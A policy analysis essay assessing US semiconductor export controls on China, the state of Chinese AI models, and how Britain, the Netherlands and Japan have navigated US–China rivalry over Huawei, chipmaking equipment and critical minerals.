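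The underlying problem is chipmaking equipment. Duchâtel names lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and design software as bottlenecks that supporters of the controls count on. The US House Select Committee on the CCP finds that weak Chinese chipmaking equipment leads to weaker chips, that China is still the world's largest market for such equipment, and that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese factories keep restricted machines running. The committee wants tighter controls, so it has reason to stress these gaps. China's heavy buying shows that it depends on foreign tools, but it also gives Chinese factories the means to expand before the rules tighten.

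The cost of all this to the Chinese state is hard to establish because Beijing publishes no total for its support to the chip industry. That support includes national and local funds, tax breaks, loans and compulsory purchasing. The third round of the national chip fund alone, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan. The fund buys shares, so the state may recover some of the money.

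Other costs don't appear in a budget. State-funded data centres that must buy Chinese processors have to accept weaker ones at rising prices. Cities also build competing factories. Duchâtel reports that many Chinese analysts regard this duplication as deliberate, because weak companies eventually fail and strong ones survive. Yu is more concerned, pointing to price wars and oversupply that have led some technology companies to seek repeated bailouts from state banks. She notes that the October framework barely addressed this threat.

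### Computing power and Chinese models

David Feith, a former US official, argues forcefully for the controls in a paper for the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank. AI companies need computing power to train models and run them for customers. China has less of it than the United States and its allies, and what it has is of lower quality. Feith's best evidence is that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their AI ambitions. He adds that the advantage will last only if Washington enforces its rules.

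The House committee found that Chinese companies lawfully bought large volumes of advanced chips and got around the controls by renting computing power through the cloud. Washington moved against such rentals only in November 2026, too recently for the effect to show. Until then, the controls still let Chinese developers get good chips, but with more trouble and in smaller numbers than their American rivals.

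They have still built strong models. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It is "open-weight", so anyone with enough hardware can download and modify it. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment by Yu's colleague James Kynge, places it third on the Vals Index, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. The risk consultancy AKE Group, in *China* (2026), cites several other combined rankings in which only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked higher. American companies have since released newer models, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

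Kynge argues in that comment that the two countries are "running very different races", though he doesn't discuss the chip controls. Chinese companies offer cheap, efficient models that foreigners can adapt, and Alibaba's Qwen family has nearly a billion downloads. American laboratories mostly keep their models closed while they pursue artificial general intelligence. If he is right, a ranking of the best models measures only one of the races. Like Yu, he also worries about jobs. Some 320 million people in China do gig work without employment protection, and AI could make their position worse.

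Kynge cites a report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. The report fits Yu's image of the gates, though Kynge doesn't make the connection. Restrictions would protect Chinese technology but weaken the open-weight strategy that has attracted users abroad.

An expert comment from Chatham House (2026), published in April before Kimi K3 appeared, argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. It partly blames smuggling and poor enforcement, but its main objection is that the policy concentrates on hardware when AI capability no longer depends on hardware in the same way.

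That objection goes too far. If chips no longer mattered, the heads of China's leading AI companies would not complain about the shortage. A high ranking shows that a company can train one excellent model, but not that it can serve that model to hundreds of millions of people or run many experiments at once. The rankings also don't show what hardware Moonshot used. Rented Nvidia chips would point to a loophole that Washington has since tried to close, while Chinese chips would point to successful substitution, which is much harder to reverse.

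### Substitution, lost sales and time gained

The strongest evidence that controls speed up substitution comes from China's chip market. In 2022 Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales there. By June 2026 Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, were set to dominate the market for AI servers, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). A few months later Huawei's Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Huawei has an interest in saying so, but Deng's report is consistent with his claim.

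American controls are only partly responsible for this. Beijing's purchasing rules shut foreign chips out of state-funded data centres even when Washington was willing to allow the sales. Duchâtel reports that Chinese experts hope the controls will bring "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration". The sales figures fit that hope, but the memory shortage doesn't. Huawei has won the customers it needs to challenge Nvidia, yet it still can't match Nvidia's best chips. The critics of the 2022 rules were right that a sales ban would give Chinese designers a market, but the limits on equipment have so far kept those designers from catching up.

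Nvidia's direct loss now looks bearable. The company sold $2.4 billion of its older Hopper chips to China under licence in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter, up 103 percent from a year earlier, so the Chinese sales made up about 2 percent of the total. That share understates the loss, because Nvidia would probably have sold far more if neither government had restricted sales. But buyers elsewhere have taken everything Nvidia could supply, and losing China has not left American chip companies short of research money, as some had feared.

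A slower loss may matter more, as Chinese engineers who write software for Huawei's chips stop depending on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The Trump administration made a similar argument for the H200 sales. According to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, the administration held that restrictions had helped Chinese competitors gain ground and that American chips should remain central to the world's AI systems.

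Nobody can observe what China would have built with unrestricted access, so the amount of time the United States has gained is uncertain. The gap of some months between the best American and Chinese models is a poor measure, because American laboratories also have more money and started earlier, so they might lead even without controls. Chinese companies, on the other hand, might have caught up by now if they could have bought every chip they wanted. The lead in chips is easier to attribute to the controls, since they restrict memory and manufacturing, the areas where Huawei is having difficulty.

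American officials have not yet agreed on what the time is for. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, by the Institute for Security and Technology in California, found that Washington sent mixed signals in January 2026, when it reopened H200 sales while Congress considered limits on remote access. Feith wants to preserve a lead in computing power, which shrinks with each powerful chip sold to China. The administration wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology, and each refused sale gives them a reason to stop. Beijing's purchasing rules make it harder to keep those developers on American technology, whatever Washington decides to sell.

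## The UK and Europe between the two powers

Washington needs Dutch help to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and Beijing wants European markets to stay open while its relations with the United States are poor. In *The struggle for the global order*, a chapter of her 2024 paper, Yu writes that since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Beijing has mainly tried to stop its ties with Washington and European capitals from deteriorating at the same time. The United States and Europe are China's two main trading partners, and it would struggle to replace both.

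### Why Beijing's efforts fall short

Yu thinks Beijing has done this badly, above all because of Russia. Chinese leaders value the partnership with Moscow, which shares their resentment of American power, and they have given it economic and diplomatic support during the war. They assure Europe that they are holding the Kremlin back from using nuclear weapons, but Yu finds that this has convinced few people in European capitals.

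Chinese experts are divided over the partnership with Russia. Feng Yujun of Peking University argued in the Economist that moving closer to Russia would unite the West against China. Sun Zhuangzhi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants closer ties because he thinks Russia has fair grievances against NATO. Yu told The Diplomat that many specialists believe the Europeans would not have responded in kind if Beijing had sided with them over Ukraine.

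Nobody can test that belief, because Beijing never made the concession, but an earlier episode counts against it. In December 2020, weeks before Biden took office, the EU responded to a Chinese offer by agreeing in principle to an investment treaty that promised European companies better access to China. On 3 March 2021, Charles Parton, a former British diplomat, said he thought Beijing had timed the deal to divide Europe from the Americans. He and Yu were giving evidence for the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK’s security and trade relationship with China* (2021). Less than three weeks later, the EU imposed sanctions over Xinjiang, Beijing retaliated against members of the European Parliament, and the parliament froze the treaty in response.

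Yu had pointed to this danger at the hearing. She said that Beijing wanted foreign investment but was also running "a very toxic, assertive diplomacy", and that the two conflicted.

### Her advice to Britain

Yu also gave her most detailed advice on British policy at the Lords hearing. She told the committee that China wanted three things from the UK: a safe place to invest and trade, an alternative market as relations with Washington worsened, and the approval of a rich democracy. Britain had given that approval in 2015 by joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China leads. Until the Brexit vote, Beijing had also hoped that Britain would argue China's case inside the EU.

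Yu supported the National Security and Investment Bill, which strengthened ministers' power to block risky foreign investments, and said the government had to use it consistently. Chinese entrepreneurs were already asking whether the bill meant Britain no longer wanted foreign money. She argued that officials should work out in each case whether an investor was serving the Chinese state or simply trying to make a profit.

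Parton thought ownership was irrelevant, since even a private Chinese company would obey an order from the Communist Party. He wanted officials to ask what technology the investor would obtain. For chips and telecoms, his test is better, because British officials can examine a technology far more easily than a company's relations with the party. Yu herself accepted that Chinese companies must sometimes follow party orders, so a company that passes her test when it invests could still receive such an order later.

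They also disagreed about sending British aircraft carriers to the South China Sea. Yu saw no fundamental geopolitical conflict between Britain and China and could not see what Britain would gain from it. Parton replied that Britain had an interest in upholding the law of the sea. Yu's choice of Asian partner for Britain was Japan, which agrees with London and Washington on security but trades heavily with China.

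Yu expected the commercial rewards to shrink because the 14th Five-Year Plan would direct more Chinese capital to projects at home, and investment in Europe would gradually fall. Britain's advantage was in services, whereas France and Germany sold aircraft and machinery. She suggested that Britain could help write the World Trade Organization's rules on services.

Yu did not give the committee a view on Huawei, the hardest technology decision Britain had faced over China.

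### Huawei and the British 5G network

In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government tried to compromise. It kept Huawei out of the sensitive core of Britain's 5G networks but let the company supply up to 35 percent of the rest, mostly masts and antennas. The Trump administration lobbied hard for a complete ban. Some Conservative MPs also wanted one and rebelled in March.

In May Washington changed its export rules so that Huawei could no longer have its chips made with American tools. British security officials, who had spent years inspecting Huawei's equipment, now expected the company to switch to unfamiliar chips and concluded that they could not vouch for its future products. In July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, told Parliament that the year's decisions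 would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion.

On the 2021 Chatham House panel, James Kynge said Britain was removing the equipment largely because of American pressure. The order of events supports him, since the government gave up the compromise only after the American rule had changed the product it was buying. But opinion in Britain was also turning against Beijing over Hong Kong, Xinjiang and the pandemic, as Parton told the Lords, so the compromise might have collapsed anyway.

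### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines

Five companies dominate the market for chipmaking equipment. Three are American, and the others are Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands, according to Nordin (2023), in *EU-U.S. Convergence on China Chip Sanctions*. ASML makes lithography machines, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had been unable to get the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, since 2019. SMIC still made a 7-nanometre chip with older deep ultraviolet machines, which contained too little American technology to fall under the US rules of October 2022.

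The Biden administration therefore asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to write their own rules. American toolmakers had a commercial interest in this and had warned that controls on them alone would make them less competitive.

The Dutch resisted at first. In November 2022 their trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would not simply align itself with American policy. ASML opposed limits on its older machines, arguing that they would disrupt supply chains during a global shortage. Xi Jinping met Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the G20 summit that month, invited him to Beijing and urged him not to "decouple". American officials hinted that they could extend their own rules to any product with an American component, which would have taken the decision away from the Dutch government.

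The three governments reached a tentative agreement in late January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Dutch followed on 1 September with rules that covered advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Neither country's rules name China. Japan said it would still allow sales for certified non-military uses.

The cost is harder to estimate than in the Huawei case. China made up 29 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, so the companies had a lot to lose. But Chinese chipmakers rushed to stockpile machines before the rules took effect, and these early sales would have hidden some of the loss at first. The Dutch and Japanese governments also risked retaliation from Beijing, which had begun to restrict exports of metals used in chips.

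Both cases bear on Yu's remark at the 2021 panel that everyone, including China, the United States and the UK, wants to have their cake and eat it. She was talking about the split in technology and the internet generally, and argued that countries no longer divide neatly into two camps. Kynge thought Washington would force its allies to separate from Chinese suppliers wherever it saw a clear strategic interest, even though Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, had just said he would not demand blanket loyalty.

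Yu's remark describes what governments want, but Kynge was right about what happens when Washington objects, at least on Huawei and chipmaking machines. Britain tried to keep American goodwill while buying cheap Chinese equipment, and this lasted less than six months. The Dutch got somewhat better terms because they wrote their own rules and kept the power to grant licences.

In most other trade, Europe has continued to deal with both powers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called her policy "de-risking", by which she meant closer control of sensitive technologies and more trade in everything else. Phenomenal World (2026) lists Washington's failure to recruit other countries against China among the reasons why it sought a rapprochement with Beijing this year. This is consistent with Kynge, who never claimed that Washington could dictate all of Europe's trade.

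### Minerals and the truce

Europe is also exposed to Chinese export controls. When Beijing announced export licensing for gallium and germanium in July 2023, China produced 98 percent of the world's gallium and 68 percent of its germanium, by Nordin's figures. Manufacturers use both metals in chips, electric cars and solar cells. The rules applied to buyers everywhere, although a former Chinese vice-minister of commerce openly linked them to American technology restrictions and warned that they were only the beginning. Other countries could produce the metals, but production is slow, expensive and not very profitable.

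Parton told the Lords in 2021 that people exaggerated the damage China could do to Britain's economy. British exports to China had risen after a quarrel over the Dalai Lama's visit in 2012, and Chinese money made up only about 0.2 percent of the stock of investment in the UK. This was good evidence about exports and investment, but it was of little use for judging the risk to mineral supplies, because a magnet maker without rare earths may have to stop production, whereas a distiller who loses Chinese customers can look for others.

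Under the Busan truce, Beijing suspended the much wider rare-earth controls it had introduced in October 2025. RealClearWorld's *Trump, Xi, and the Case for Strategic Calm* (2026) describes the benefit in terms of American access, but European manufacturers need the same materials. Their supply now depends partly on a bargain between Trump and Xi that runs only until January 2027. If it collapses over American chip rules, European factories could run short of rare earths because of a dispute in which their governments had no part.

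### British policy in 2026

British ministers have decided they can't avoid dealing with China. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, told MPs in June 2025 that not engaging was "no choice at all", in a statement that Westminster Brief's *China audit* reproduces. He noted that China and Hong Kong together were Britain's third-largest trading partner and that China dominated the supply of critical minerals. The government's formula is to cooperate where it can, compete where it needs to and challenge where it must. IPPR's *Starmer’s China visit reflects Britain’s post-Brexit reality* (2026), a London think tank commentary, supports more engagement but finds the boundaries between the three blurred in practice.

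Keir Starmer visited Beijing in January 2026, the first British prime minister to do so since Theresa May in 2018, and reported progress with Xi. Trump then called closer engagement "very dangerous", according to Chatham House's *UK in China* (2026), a podcast on which Yu discussed the trip. Yu had argued in 2024 that Russia was an obstacle to closer ties, and it still is. In a Commons exchange with the Conservative MP Julian Lewis, Yvette Cooper, Lammy's successor as foreign secretary, called China's support for Russia in Ukraine a threat to British security.

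Chatham House's *Starmer's China visit is the big story* (2026), an expert comment published just before the trip, raises concerns about less obvious kinds of dependence. China is the main supplier of Britain's solar panels, and Octopus Energy, the country's largest electricity supplier, has made a deal with the Chinese turbine manufacturer Ming Yang. The comment says that complete decoupling in renewable energy or rare-earth processing is "neither possible nor prudent". It criticises the government for having no clear red lines and for scattering responsibility across departments, and it suggests a permanent cabinet committee on economic security. Red lines would also give Chinese investors the consistency that Yu asked for in 2021. In June 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee was still taking evidence on the economic relationship, and it questioned the trade minister,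 Chris Bryant, for *China and the UK economy* (2026).

Chatham House's *Trump and Xi won't reset the China–US rivalry* (2025) recommends that Britain and Europe adopt "truly independent" China policies instead of following Washington, partly because the Trump administration kept surprising its allies, for example with its reversals on Nvidia sales. The advice is sound for most trade but much harder to follow in semiconductors and telecoms, where a change in American rules can still undo a European decision, as happened to Britain in 2020.

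Europe also has a dispute with China that is largely unrelated to Washington. Chatham House's *‘China shock 2.0’ and Europe’s industrial future* (2026) describes China's ability to make high-technology goods cheaply and in huge quantities as a serious challenge to European industry. David Lubin, a colleague of Yu's who writes on China's economy, nevertheless thinks relations have improved. In *China and its trading partners are moving towards an economic peace* (2026), he writes that Beijing appears to have embraced economic stability with both the United States and the EU, though its currency and export model still threaten that stability.

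If Lubin is right, Beijing has for now achieved what Yu said in 2024 it wanted, to avoid falling out with both at once. He sees the danger in Chinese economic policy, while she saw it mainly in Ukraine, which remains a concern. In *Yalta this is not*, Maddox (2026) called Xi's November meeting with Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen a risk for Ukraine and "a sobering image for Europe". Xi evidently still thinks the partnership with Moscow is worth the damage to his relations with European governments.
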